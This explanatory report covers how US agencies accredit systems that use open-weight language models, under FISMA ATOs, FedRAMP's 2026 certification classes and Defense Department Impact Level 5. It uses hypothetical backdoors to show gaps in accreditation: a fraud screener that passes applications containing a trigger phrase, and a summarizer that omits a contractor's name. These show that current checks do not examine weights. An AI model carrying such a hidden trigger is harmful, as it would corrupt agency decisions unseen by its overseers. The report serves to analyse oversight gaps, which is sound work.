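# Security accreditation of open-weight AI models for government use

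## What are public model weights, and what is accreditation?

Security accreditation is the formal process by which a government decides whether a computer system is safe enough to handle official data. United States agencies have accredited websites, databases and email systems for decades, and they now do the same with systems that use large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Anyone can download and run some of these models. A downloaded model appeals to agencies because it lets them keep their data on their own machines. But it is harder to review than older software, because its behavior depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that no reviewer can read the way a programmer reads code.

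### What a downloaded model contains

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights. A developer starts with roughly random values, has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in the same way to make the model follow instructions. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and determine how the model responds. A single weight generally has no meaning that a person could look up.

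OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, which the company released on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, is a typical package. The weights fill 15 files of a little over 4 gigabytes each, about 65 gigabytes in total. The other files the model needs are much smaller. A 2-kilobyte configuration file describes the network's structure, such as its number of layers. The 28-megabyte tokenizer is the table for splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat template arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages in the format used in training, and a 177-byte file holds settings for generating text.

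Inference software turns these files into a working model. Two common programs are vLLM and SGLang, and the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, has commands for starting either one. The software reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape and copies the weights into the memory of the graphics processors. When a user sends a message, the software puts it into the chat template, and the tokenizer replaces each token with an integer. The network then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches a token that marks the end of the answer.

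The computation runs on whatever machine the operator chooses and doesn't send data back to the developer. Weights alone "cannot reveal anything to their creators", according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

Some packages also include a program. Kimi K3 is tagged "custom code" on Hugging Face, and the loading instructions there turn on a setting that lets the software run Python files from the package. A security team can review those files like any other code.

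### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, keeps the weights private, and customers send text to a service and get text back.

An open-weight model is a model whose weights are public but whose training data and training code are not. Kimi K3 roughly fits this definition, although Moonshot released parts of its infrastructure along with the weights and a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, which put the model's benchmark scores close to those of Fable 5. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the training data and the methods Moonshot used to collect and label it as undisclosed. Public weights let other organizations host and modify the model, as Scientific American noted in *China's open AI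 strategy is changing the race*, but Moonshot's license supplies it "as is", with no warranty of any kind.

With a fully open model, the architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. Olmo 3, which the American research institute Ai2 released in November 2025, is the standard example. InfoQ (2025) reported that permissive licenses cover all its models, datasets and training artifacts. The release also includes training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, so outsiders can trace how the final weights were produced. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* states that the models are not huge. The larger one has 32 billion weights, roughly a quarter of the number in gpt-oss-120b. An agency that wants the strongest model it can host itself will therefore usually choose an open-weight one, and will have the weights but not the code and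 data used to produce them.

### How the US government approves a computer system

Federal accreditation is based on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). Congress passed the original version in 2002 and amended it in 2014. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes the technical standards, summarizes the duties in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) Background*. Each agency must run an agency-wide security program and protect information in proportion to the harm that its disclosure, alteration or loss would do. This duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Whether something is a federal information system depends on who uses or operates it, so the law covers a free model on an agency's own server just as it covers purchased software.

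Protection in proportion to harm needs a measure of harm, and agencies take theirs from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Officials consider three kinds of loss for each type of information in the system: someone discloses it without permission (a loss of confidentiality), someone improperly changes or destroys it (integrity), or people who need it cannot get it (availability). They rate each loss low if the effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life. The system as a whole then takes the highest rating in each column. NIST illustrates the rule with a contracting office's system for large purchases:

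| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The purchasing system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The highest entry in the bottom row sets the overall level, so this is a moderate system.

The level determines which safeguards the system needs. NIST catalogues these safeguards in Special Publication 800-53 and calls each one a control. Many controls are technical, such as keeping proper logs. Others concern people and routines, such as making sure that employees lose their access when they leave. In a companion volume, Ross and Pillitteri set out a baseline of controls for each level. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* counts 149 controls in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high, including enhancements, which are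 stricter additions to a basic control. NIST keeps revising the catalogue, and its August 2025 release concentrated on the security of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025).

The process ends with an authorization to operate (ATO), a decision made by a senior executive of the agency called the authorizing official. NIST's glossary, under *security authorization (to operate)*, defines it as a management decision to run a system and "to explicitly accept the risk". An ATO therefore means that a named official has looked at the remaining weaknesses and agreed to answer for them, not that the system is guaranteed to be secure. A deputy may do the preparatory work, but only the authorizing official can accept the risk, and NIST (2021) bars the owner of a system from authorizing it.

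Two other schemes apply only to cloud services. FedRAMP is a government-wide program that assesses the security of a cloud service in a form that many agencies can reuse. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) sets out the program's purpose for agencies. The Impact Levels are the Defense Department's own scale for cloud services. Level 5 covers the department's more sensitive unclassified data and unclassified national security systems.

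### One system, from rating to signature

People and organizations find and apply for federal grants on Grants.gov, which a contractor operates for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2025), the system holds names, addresses and phone numbers and, for a small subset of applications, Social Security numbers and financial account details. HHS rates the system moderate, which under the NIST standard means that a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm to applicants or to the agencies that award the grants.

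That rating corresponds to the moderate baseline. The next steps vary somewhat by agency. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, part of HHS, describes its own process in unusual detail in *Authorization to Operate (ATO)*, and a system like Grants.gov would go through a similar one.

The project team first defines the system's boundary, which sets which components the approval will cover. It then writes a security plan that explains how the system meets each control. Some of these can be inherited controls, which are safeguards that an approved platform already provides. For example, Grants.gov sends its email through a service on Amazon's cloud, which has its own FedRAMP approval, and Amazon would be responsible for the locks on the data center doors for that part of the system.

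Assessors then look for proof that the system matches the plan. They collect scan results, policies and screenshots, and check for outdated software. At the Medicare agency, specialists also run a penetration test, attacking the system as an intruder would. The team has 25 days to repair what they find. Anything that takes longer goes into a plan of action and milestones, a running list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

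The system owner sends the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the list of weaknesses to the authorizing official, who can sign an authorization to operate (ATO), refuse it, or sign it with conditions on how the system may run. HHS reported in mid-2025 that Grants.gov had an ATO and that a renewal was under way, and gave 7 September 2025 as the actual or planned date. The Medicare agency generally requires renewal every three years and after any major change. EPA (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the end date for the ATO on its records-request software.

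### Backdoors, triggers and what the process examines

Agencies are already starting to add language models to systems of this kind. In 2025, HHS was developing a help chatbot for Grants.gov using OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Suppose HHS instead downloaded an open-weight model to screen grant applications for signs of fraud, and someone involved in training the model had taught it to pass any application containing the words "blue heron partnership".

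That exception is a backdoor, meaning behavior planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. Here the trigger is the three-word phrase. The model does its job well on every application without the phrase, so a tester who does not know the phrase would see a good fraud detector.

The accreditation process has few points at which anyone would notice the backdoor. The system's rating would not change, because it depends on the information in the system. NIST acknowledged in a footnote to the 2004 standard that running programs "could be subject to security categorization as well", but left them out for simplicity, assuming that the ratings of the data would cover the worst case. Most of the controls would also be in order. Staff who leave would lose their accounts, the logs would be complete, and the inference software would have its latest patches.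 The penetration testers would look for a way to break in, but this attacker does not need one, because the trigger arrives inside an ordinary application through the public website. A source code review would cover the inference software and any Python files in the package, neither of which contains the backdoor.

NIST expects the authorizing official to weigh supply chain risk, and a careful official might ask who trained the model. The answers would still concern the people and companies around the weights. Understanding AI reported that, for Chinese models, current techniques cannot rule out compromised output without access to the training data, although Lambert thinks those models are probably safe. Accreditation covers a system and the people who run it, but the backdoor is among the billions of learned weights that make the model useful. HHS could have every control working and a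 signed ATO on file, and each application with the right three words would still go through.

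## Does FedRAMP certify the model or the service that runs it?

FedRAMP certifies the service that runs the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to agencies can apply for certification, but a developer that only posts weights for download has no cloud service to submit. It is less clear to what extent an assessment of the service also covers the model, and the rules FedRAMP issued in June 2026 answer only part of that question.

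### Which uses fall within the program

Young's 2024 memorandum, M-24-15, sets FedRAMP's scope. It came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies manage their money and technology. According to the passage FedRAMP reproduces, the program covers cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf. OMB excluded search engines, social media, services that supply commercial information without collecting federal information, and minor services whose compromise would pose negligible risk. It also excluded systems that serve only one agency's operations, which matters to an agency that hosts a model's weights for itself.

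Whether an exclusion applies depends on how the agency uses a service. FedRAMP covers an AI coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot or Claude Code when an agency's programmers use it on a private code repository, because the assistant could expose information the agency wants to protect. Use on public code is excluded. FedRAMP treats a public chatbot as a kind of search engine if staff enter only public or non-sensitive information.

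When it is unclear whether a use falls under FedRAMP, the program gives agencies four questions, none of which concerns which model the service runs. Will the service handle sensitive information that the agency has a legal duty to oversee? Does the agency need to administer its own section of the service? Will the agency connect the service to its login and security systems? Could other agencies reasonably be expected to use it? The use is inside the program if all four answers are yes and outside it if all four are no. If the answers are mixed, the agency alone decides.

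### Classes A to D, Rev5 and 20x

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. It had already switched from "authorization" to "certification", and from impact levels to classes, on 4 May, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). The statute still uses "authorization", so FedRAMP's definitions treat a certified service as one that meets the legal requirement to be authorized (FedRAMP, 2026). They describe a class as a category of assurance, which rises from minimal in Class A to significant in Class D.

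The certification rules of FedRAMP (2026) show what the classes mean for a provider, FedRAMP's word for the company that runs the cloud service:

| Class | Former level | Fresh independent assessment | Automated checks for each security indicator (20x only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | At least 1 recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least 2 required |
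| D | High | Required | At least 4 required |

A Class A applicant must instead have passed another review within the past 12 months, such as SOC 2 Type II, a commercial audit that many software companies already undergo.

Certification also comes in two types. The older type, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls and relies mainly on the provider's written explanations of how it meets each control. The newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of these outcomes, such as persistently reviewing and auditing logs. A Class C provider must have at least two automated methods of confirming that it meets each one.

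A Rev5 provider has traditionally needed an agency sponsor, which completes its own ATO and sends FedRAMP the signed letter, whereas a 20x provider applies to FedRAMP directly. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot and that the new rules would become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. *Time for a Change* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that Rev5 status itself will end by the close of 2028.

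A provider must keep reporting to stay certified. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the quarterly report that each provider must now produce. The report covers changes to the certification data, vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept, security incidents, and the agencies that use the service directly.

### What an assessor checks

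Private firms do most of the examining, but FedRAMP makes the final assessment. FedRAMP now calls these firms independent assessment services. Many people in the industry still use the older name, third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs), which FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces to the program's founding memorandum of 2011.

In its guidance for these firms, FedRAMP divides the work into verification and validation. Verification establishes whether the provider did what it documented, and validation establishes whether the measures produce the intended results. For example, a provider may document that it disables an administrator's account after suspicious activity. The assessor would verify this by looking for the mechanism in the live system, and might validate it by triggering the mechanism and checking whether the account is disabled. FedRAMP wants both checks done on the operating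 service because documents cannot prove that a safeguard exists or works.

In context, "intended results" refers to the results of security measures, not the answers a model gives. An assessor who followed the guidance closely would learn whether the provider restricts access to the model and logs its use, but could finish the assessment without prompting the model.

### Are someone else's weights part of the service?

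FedRAMP certifies a "cloud service offering", and the assessment covers only what is inside the offering's boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to include within that boundary every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data.

Neither the test nor FedRAMP's definitions mention model weights, so their status depends on the general terms. An information resource can be hardware, software, code, another cloud service, staff or policies. "Handling" data means doing anything with it, including processing it. When a provider hosts a model, the inference software combines the weights with everything an agency employee types. A backdoor in the weights could also change the output the agency receives, which is a loss of integrity. Weights on the provider's own servers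 therefore seem to fall inside the boundary. This is an inference from the definitions, but it is hard to see how a provider could argue the opposite.

It is harder to tell whether the weights count as a third-party resource, which would bring extra paperwork. For each third-party resource that meets the scope test, the provider must document:

1. how it uses and configures the resource in general;
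2. why it uses the resource;
3. what it does to reduce the potential impact on federal customer data;
4. what compensating controls, meaning substitute safeguards, it has for the same purpose.

FedRAMP defines a third-party information resource as one "not entirely included in the Minimum Assessment Scope". Weights that another company trained are third-party in the ordinary sense, but they meet this definition only if the assessment doesn't cover all of them. If a provider sends prompts to a model that another company hosts, that company's servers lie outside the assessment, and the provider must document all four points. If the provider downloads the same model and runs it on its own servers, the weights lie entirely inside the assessment, and on a literal reading the four points no longer apply.

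FedRAMP may not have meant this. Its change log for 2 November 2026 describes a new tab in the Marketplace, the public catalogue of certified services, that lists third-party resources "within" an offering's assessment scope. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that places such resources at least partly outside it. A cautious provider could reasonably document downloaded weights anyway. Covering all four points would tell an agency how the provider uses the model and protects data around it, but the provider would not have to name who trained the model or describe the training data. FedRAMP's list of mandatory rules for Class A providers omits the third-party rule.

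The 20x security indicators come closer to the problem. One requires the provider to keep identifying, reviewing and mitigating potential supply chain risks, and FedRAMP links it to 31 entries in NIST's catalogue. Another requires automatic monitoring of third-party software for newly reported vulnerabilities. A third requires cryptographic checks that resources are intact, which can show that a file has not changed but not whether it was safe to begin with. An assessor could use the first indicator to ask hard questions about a model's developer, but none of the 46 indicators requires this, because none mentions weights, training data or backdoors. A Class A provider must address only seven indicators, and these three are not among them.

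### A certified service adds an open-weight model

A hypothetical company has a document assistant with a 20x Class C certification. The assistant runs one language model on the company's own servers, and several agencies use it to summarize case files. Customers have asked for a cheaper option, so an engineer downloads an open-weight model about the size of gpt-oss-120b and loads it onto the service's existing graphics processors.

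The company first has to decide what kind of change this is. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives the order of the questions for any change likely to affect the system's security or privacy substantively:

1. A change of certification class for the whole service needs a new assessment.
2. A routine recurring change, such as ordinary patching, needs no notice.
3. A transformative change, one that introduces substantial new risks, needs notice in advance.
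4. Anything else is an adaptive change, and notice can come afterwards.

FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include giving an already approved AI service another model, as long as no new service gets access to agency data. A company that hosts the new model itself meets this condition because the data goes nowhere new. The example is fairly recent. In the draft guidance that FedRAMP released for comment in May 2025, the lists of adaptive and transformative changes did not mention AI.

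FedRAMP defines an adaptive change as one that "does not introduce substantive potential security risks that need to be assessed in depth". By listing new models as adaptive changes, FedRAMP treats adding more than 100 billion unexamined weights as a change that normally needs no deep assessment. A provider with particular doubts about a model could still classify the change as transformative. The provider makes that judgment itself, but it must keep records of its reasoning that FedRAMP can ask to see.

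The outcome would be different if the company sent its customers' prompts to another firm's model service. FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes include integrating a new third-party service when it affects federal data in a new way.

| | Company hosts the downloaded weights | Company sends prompts to an outside model service |
|---|---|---|
| Likely category | Adaptive | Transformative |
| Notice before the change | None | At least 30 business days before, and again at least 10 before |
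| Notice after the change | Within 10 business days of finishing | Within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of completing verification |
| Outside assessor reviews the plan | Not required | Recommended where a person needs to judge the security decisions |

Training a model on federal customer data would also move the company into the right-hand column. In both cases the stricter treatment depends on what happens to the agency's data. That makes sense if the worry is a leak, but a backdoor comes with the weights and can do harm even if no agency data leaks.

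Our company is in the left-hand column. It switches on the new model, checks that existing functions and security settings still work, and then has 10 business days to notify "all necessary parties", which always include FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service. The notice must contain the service's FedRAMP number, the type of change and why the company chose that type, a short description of the change, the reason for it, its effect on customers, and the plan and timetable for making the change and checking the affected security indicators. The company also attaches its business or security impact analysis and gives the name and title of the person who approved the change. If an assessor took part, or the change relates to a known vulnerability, the notice must say so. The company must keep past notices available for 12 months.

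A notice must also summarize any new risks that the provider has identified. The company has not looked for a trigger in the weights and has no obligation to look, so it can truthfully report no new risks. Even if someone on the developer's staff had trained the model to omit one contractor's name from every summary, the notice would still be complete. The company also does not have to disclose in the notice who trained the model.

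An agency might object once the notice arrives, but by then the model may have been answering questions for two weeks. The May 2026 preview of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* requires an agency to email FedRAMP when a provider's ongoing reports raise concerns serious enough that the agency may stop using the service. The annual independent assessment comes later and covers the same indicators as before.

The rules would be more useful if someone outside the process found the backdoor first and published it. FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in software and procedures, "intentional or unintentional", so a backdoor that corrupted an agency's results would arguably qualify. The company's monitoring of third-party software should then pick up the report, and the company would have to evaluate the problem and respond.

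### Priority for AI services, and the first full Class C certification

FedRAMP has had one opportunity to write requirements specifically for AI. On 18 August 2025 it began moving certain AI services to the front of the queue, namely conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. The criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published required a service to:

1. offer features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, access limits based on a person's role, and real-time analytics;
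2. guarantee that it separates and protects customer data, and that nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission;
3. show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers;
4. be available through the General Services Administration's main purchasing schedule;
5. be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

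Only the second criterion mentions training, and it concerns what a model learns from the government after deployment. None of the five covers what the model learned before the government bought it. A service could therefore meet all five whether it was built on a fully open model or on weights of unknown origin, and neither choice would give it an advantage.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first service on the list. At the time, OpenAI planned to finish at the Low level by early November 2025. A year later, ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the 20x pilot, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

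The first Class C certification under the complete 2026 rules went to Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine. FedScoop had earlier reported a deal that offered Perplexity's product to agencies for 25 cents each through the same purchasing schedule. In May 2026, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* (2026) still listed the service as Class B, with a certification dated 1 February. The Class C certification dates from 28 October, and Perplexity's assessor, 360 Advanced (2026), announced it on 2 November. Will reported that the Class C certification lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use the platform.

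EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the review. As the rules require, 360 Advanced examined the security indicators within the assessment scope, the automated methods that test them, and the machine-readable evidence. These checks give an agency real assurance about the platform, but they are not a finding about the models that write Perplexity's answers.

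Few other companies had progressed as far in the process. In early November, Will counted seven Class A certifications under 20x and no full certifications in Classes B or D, though nearly 100 products had started the process.

### Who pays the assessor

Perplexity's assessor was a private firm, and under FedRAMP the company being assessed hires and pays its assessor. ProPublica criticized this arrangement in an investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data. FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams showing where the suite encrypts data as it moves between servers. According to a former reviewer, two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, since they might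 not want to put them in a report their client would read.

Kratos told ProPublica that it "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet. It said Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams, and Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation. FedRAMP approved the suite in December 2024, partly because several agencies already depended on it, even though FedRAMP's own team had reported a lack of confidence in assessing the suite's security.

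In response to the criticism, the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that paying assessors this way creates no "inherent conflict of interest" as long as the auditors are professionals who meet their contractual and ethical duties. It added that assessors should record any problem as a formal finding so that the provider can fix it. That fairly describes how commercial auditing works, in finance as well as in security, but it does not explain why FedRAMP needed a private channel. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, has since applied ProPublica's reporting to AI and counts reliance on paid assessors among its lessons for agencies adopting the technology.

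For open-weight models, who pays the assessor is a secondary question, because an assessor paid by the government would follow the same rules, which do not require anyone to examine the weights. The GCC High reviewers knew what they were missing and could keep asking Microsoft for it. But a provider that has downloaded an open-weight model does not have the training data, so it could not supply it even if a reviewer insisted.

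The General Services Administration also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Former officials called that a retreat. Eric Mill, who helped write M-24-15, said the public doesn't expect FedRAMP "to say they're just a paper-pusher". Either way, the authorizing official at each agency still has to sign for the risk, and may be relying on a certification package that contains no information about where the model came from.

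## What does Impact Level 5 add for military use?

For Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Defense Department starts from a FedRAMP assessment and adds rules about where the computers are, who works on them and how they connect to military networks. A military authorizing official therefore has more evidence about a cloud service than a civilian official does, but very little of the extra evidence is about the model.

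### The four levels

The rules come from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks and approves cloud services for them. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, which are separate from FedRAMP's former impact levels. The guide predates FedRAMP's new vocabulary, so "High" in this section means what FedRAMP now calls Class D.

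| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public information, and other unclassified information whose disclosure would do limited harm | Controlled unclassified information and other mission data | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Classified information up to Secret |
| Separation | Any customers may share the hardware | Other customers may share the hardware, with strong virtual separation | Only federal customers may share the hardware | Dedicated hardware in a closed environment |
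| Location | US jurisdiction, though copies of nonsensitive data may be cached abroad | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction, in a facility approved for classified work |
| Minimum background check for the provider's staff | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or generally Tier 4 with access to customer data | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 for the most sensitive posts |
| Usual connection for military users | Internet | Private link to the unclassified military network | Private link to the unclassified military network | Private link to the Secret network |

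Controlled unclassified information is information that agencies must or may safeguard under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, although it is not classified. A national security system is one used for work such as intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The tiers are levels of federal background investigation, and Tier 5 is the most thorough. From IL4 upward, the provider's administrators must also be US citizens, nationals or "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents.

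The clearest difference between IL4 and IL5 is who else may use the hardware. An IL4 service can share machines with ordinary companies as long as software keeps the customers apart (logical separation). At IL5, other federal agencies may share them, but state governments and private customers may not. The guide is not entirely consistent about this, because a more general passage accepts logical separation at IL5 as well. DISA has marked the IL5 rules as under review.

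Most military users reach an IL4 or IL5 service from the department's unclassified network, NIPRNet, through a monitored gateway. The gateway's firewall lets in replies to requests from the military side and blocks traffic that starts in the cloud unless someone has specifically authorized it. This would help if an intruder took over a cloud server and tried to reach a military network from there. But a language model's answer is a reply to a request, so if a soldier's prompt contained a trigger, the corrupted answer would pass through the gateway like any other.

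### What IL5 adds to FedRAMP High

DISA builds IL5 from the High baseline plus security controls from the Committee on National Security Systems, which writes security rules for national security systems. The service must meet the high standard for both confidentiality and integrity, while the customer sets availability requirements in the contract. An unclassified national security system needs a further set of controls and may not run below IL5. Some older approvals had a weaker basis, and DISA told existing IL5 services to file plans for moving to the High baseline and gave them until the end of 2025 to meet the guide's updated controls.

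DISA also sets its own values for individual controls. For example, a provider must lock an administrator's account after three failed logins until another administrator unlocks it. DISA's reviewers also ask about matters that aren't formal controls, such as how users will log in with the department's digital certificates and whether the service would keep working if the military cut itself off from the internet during a conflict. A service that passes at IL5 is automatically approved for the lower levels, which explains the common label "IL4/5".

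The requirement that comes closest to covering model weights is a supply chain plan, which every provider must submit from IL4 upward. The plan explains how the provider avoids components and software that are counterfeit or unreliable, or that "contain malicious logic or code". A backdoor in a model is arguably malicious logic, so a strict assessor could ask how the provider chose its models. However, the plan describes how the provider vets suppliers and confirms that components are authentic, so a provider could plausibly satisfy the requirement by showing that its copy of gpt-oss came from OpenAI.

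The guide's table of contents lists email, mobile code and the disposal of old storage devices, but not AI models. DISA's warning about a "back door to the NIPRNet" refers to an unguarded network route.

### Provisional authorization and the mission owner's ATO

DISA approves a provider's service by granting it a provisional authorization. At IL2, a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High counts as one automatically. Above IL2, a part of the department has to sponsor the service. The provider's independent assessor tests it against FedRAMP's requirements and DISA's additions. DISA's assessors then check the assessor's report and write an overall judgment of the risk, and DISA's authorizing official decides. The authorization covers only that service, and DISA can revoke it. The provider must give six months' notice of any change of ownership.

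DISA describes this as a provisional or partial acceptance of risk because it covers the service, not how customers will use it. The customer, whom DISA calls the mission owner, still needs an ATO from its own authorizing official. Some services have a department-wide ATO that any component can reuse. DISA's companion volume for customers, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), covers their side of the technical work.

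Suppose an Army maintenance office wants to use gpt-oss to summarize reports of helicopter faults. The office rates its information, picks the matching level, in this case IL5, and finds an approved cloud service in DISA's catalogue. The office inherits the provider's controls, such as background checks on staff, but remains responsible for its own user accounts, how it encrypts traffic, and its policies on using the service. It documents all this in an assessment package, which its authorizing official reads alongside DISA's file.

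The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for this job. The model might be good enough for summaries that a mechanic will check against the original reports, but not for deciding which helicopters may fly. DISA cannot make that distinction because it approves the service before it knows the specific use.

If an official worries about the weights, the office can add its own safeguards, or ask the provider to add them and write them into the contract. But the official would probably have to think of the problem unprompted.

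### One label for open and closed models

Amazon's approvals show how the system applies to actual models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells cloud computing to the government through GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud located in the United States. According to *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE, only US citizens administer GovCloud. This is stricter than DISA requires. GovCloud includes Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers. AWS runs the models on machines it operates, and customers send prompts and receive answers.

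In June 2025, AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* announced that Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama "within Amazon Bedrock" were approved at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. AWS was the first cloud provider to reach those levels with the two models. In FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data*, Madison Alder explained that the military levels allow the models to be used with controlled unclassified information and national security systems.

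On 29 April 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that the next group, two sizes of gpt-oss and four Nemotron models, was available in GovCloud. On 25 June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval for these models and for OpenAI's closed GPT models. The open models had therefore run in the same protected environment for eight weeks without this approval. The June announcement does not describe what reviewers did during that time.

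| Approved at High and IL4/5 | Model | What the developer has made public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude | No weights |
| June 2025 | Llama | Weights |
| June 2026 | OpenAI GPT | No weights |
| June 2026 | gpt-oss | Weights |
| June 2026 | Nemotron | Weights, datasets and training recipes, according to AWS |

In each case the approval covers Bedrock in GovCloud when it runs the named models. DISA authorizes services, though AWS's headlines give the impression that the models passed a test. If the Army office downloaded the same gpt-oss files from Hugging Face and ran them on its own server, Amazon's approval would not apply. Other providers' approvals have similar limits. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* restricts its IL5 approval to specific products, and customers must also use Google's Assured Workloads compliance package and a paid support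 plan.

Neither the three AWS posts nor FedScoop's report mentions an examination of the weights, though one may still have taken place. Amazon may test models before offering them, and DISA makes the full assessment packages available to military components but not to the public. The list of models is better evidence. Outsiders can search Nemotron's published datasets for planted examples, but they have only the weights for gpt-oss and Llama, and neither data nor weights for Claude. All of these models got the same label, so it can't depend on how much of a model's history outsiders can check. An agency might sensibly prefer Nemotron for its openness, but the approval gives it no basis for that preference.

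A secure environment limits what a malicious model can do. When gpt-oss runs in Bedrock, prompts stay on infrastructure that AWS operates, so a backdoor would have trouble sending secrets to anyone outside. This helps protect confidentiality, but the secure connection wouldn't stop a malicious model from leaving a faulty part out of a summary of a helicopter's condition that it gives to an officer.

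### GenAI.mil

The Department of War launched GenAI.mil, its own platform for AI assistants, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the platform serves a workforce of 3 million people. The department announced Grok and ChatGPT for the platform over the winter. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all three assistants are modified versions of models that the public can use. The current military products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, joined the platform on 31 August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

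IL5 clearance determines what kind of data staff may enter into a model. Gemini already had this clearance, and eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) reported that the two added models have it too. Three developers trained these models separately, and the models will sometimes disagree. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, told staff that they could now get "a first, second and third opinion". That is good advice because IL5 clearance does not mean that a model's answers are reliable.

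The models behind the products also change. In April 2026 the department added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). When ChatGPT Mil launched, a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff would soon be able to use GPT-5.6 Terra through it. The department may well review each new model before switching it on, but a user can't tell from the labels "ChatGPT Mil" and "IL5" which weights produced an answer.

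IL5 authorization also doesn't mean that the Pentagon approves of the developer. Claude had been authorized at IL5 in GovCloud for less than a year when a headline that Salcedo noted in April 2026 quoted an official as saying the Pentagon was moving to replace Anthropic.

The Personnel Center's page lists no open-weight model on GenAI.mil. The department gets such models by other routes, including Bedrock and contractors that adapt a model for a particular job. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published on 1 December, describes using further training to speed up intelligence work for a Department of War customer. Scale's service adapts open models such as Nemotron. This training changes the weights, so an adapted Nemotron is no longer the model that Amazon serves under its IL5 approval. Scale also paired requests that Nemotron should refuse with similar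 ones that it should fulfill, to test how it handles misuse. This tested the model itself, but Scale did it as part of its own product work.

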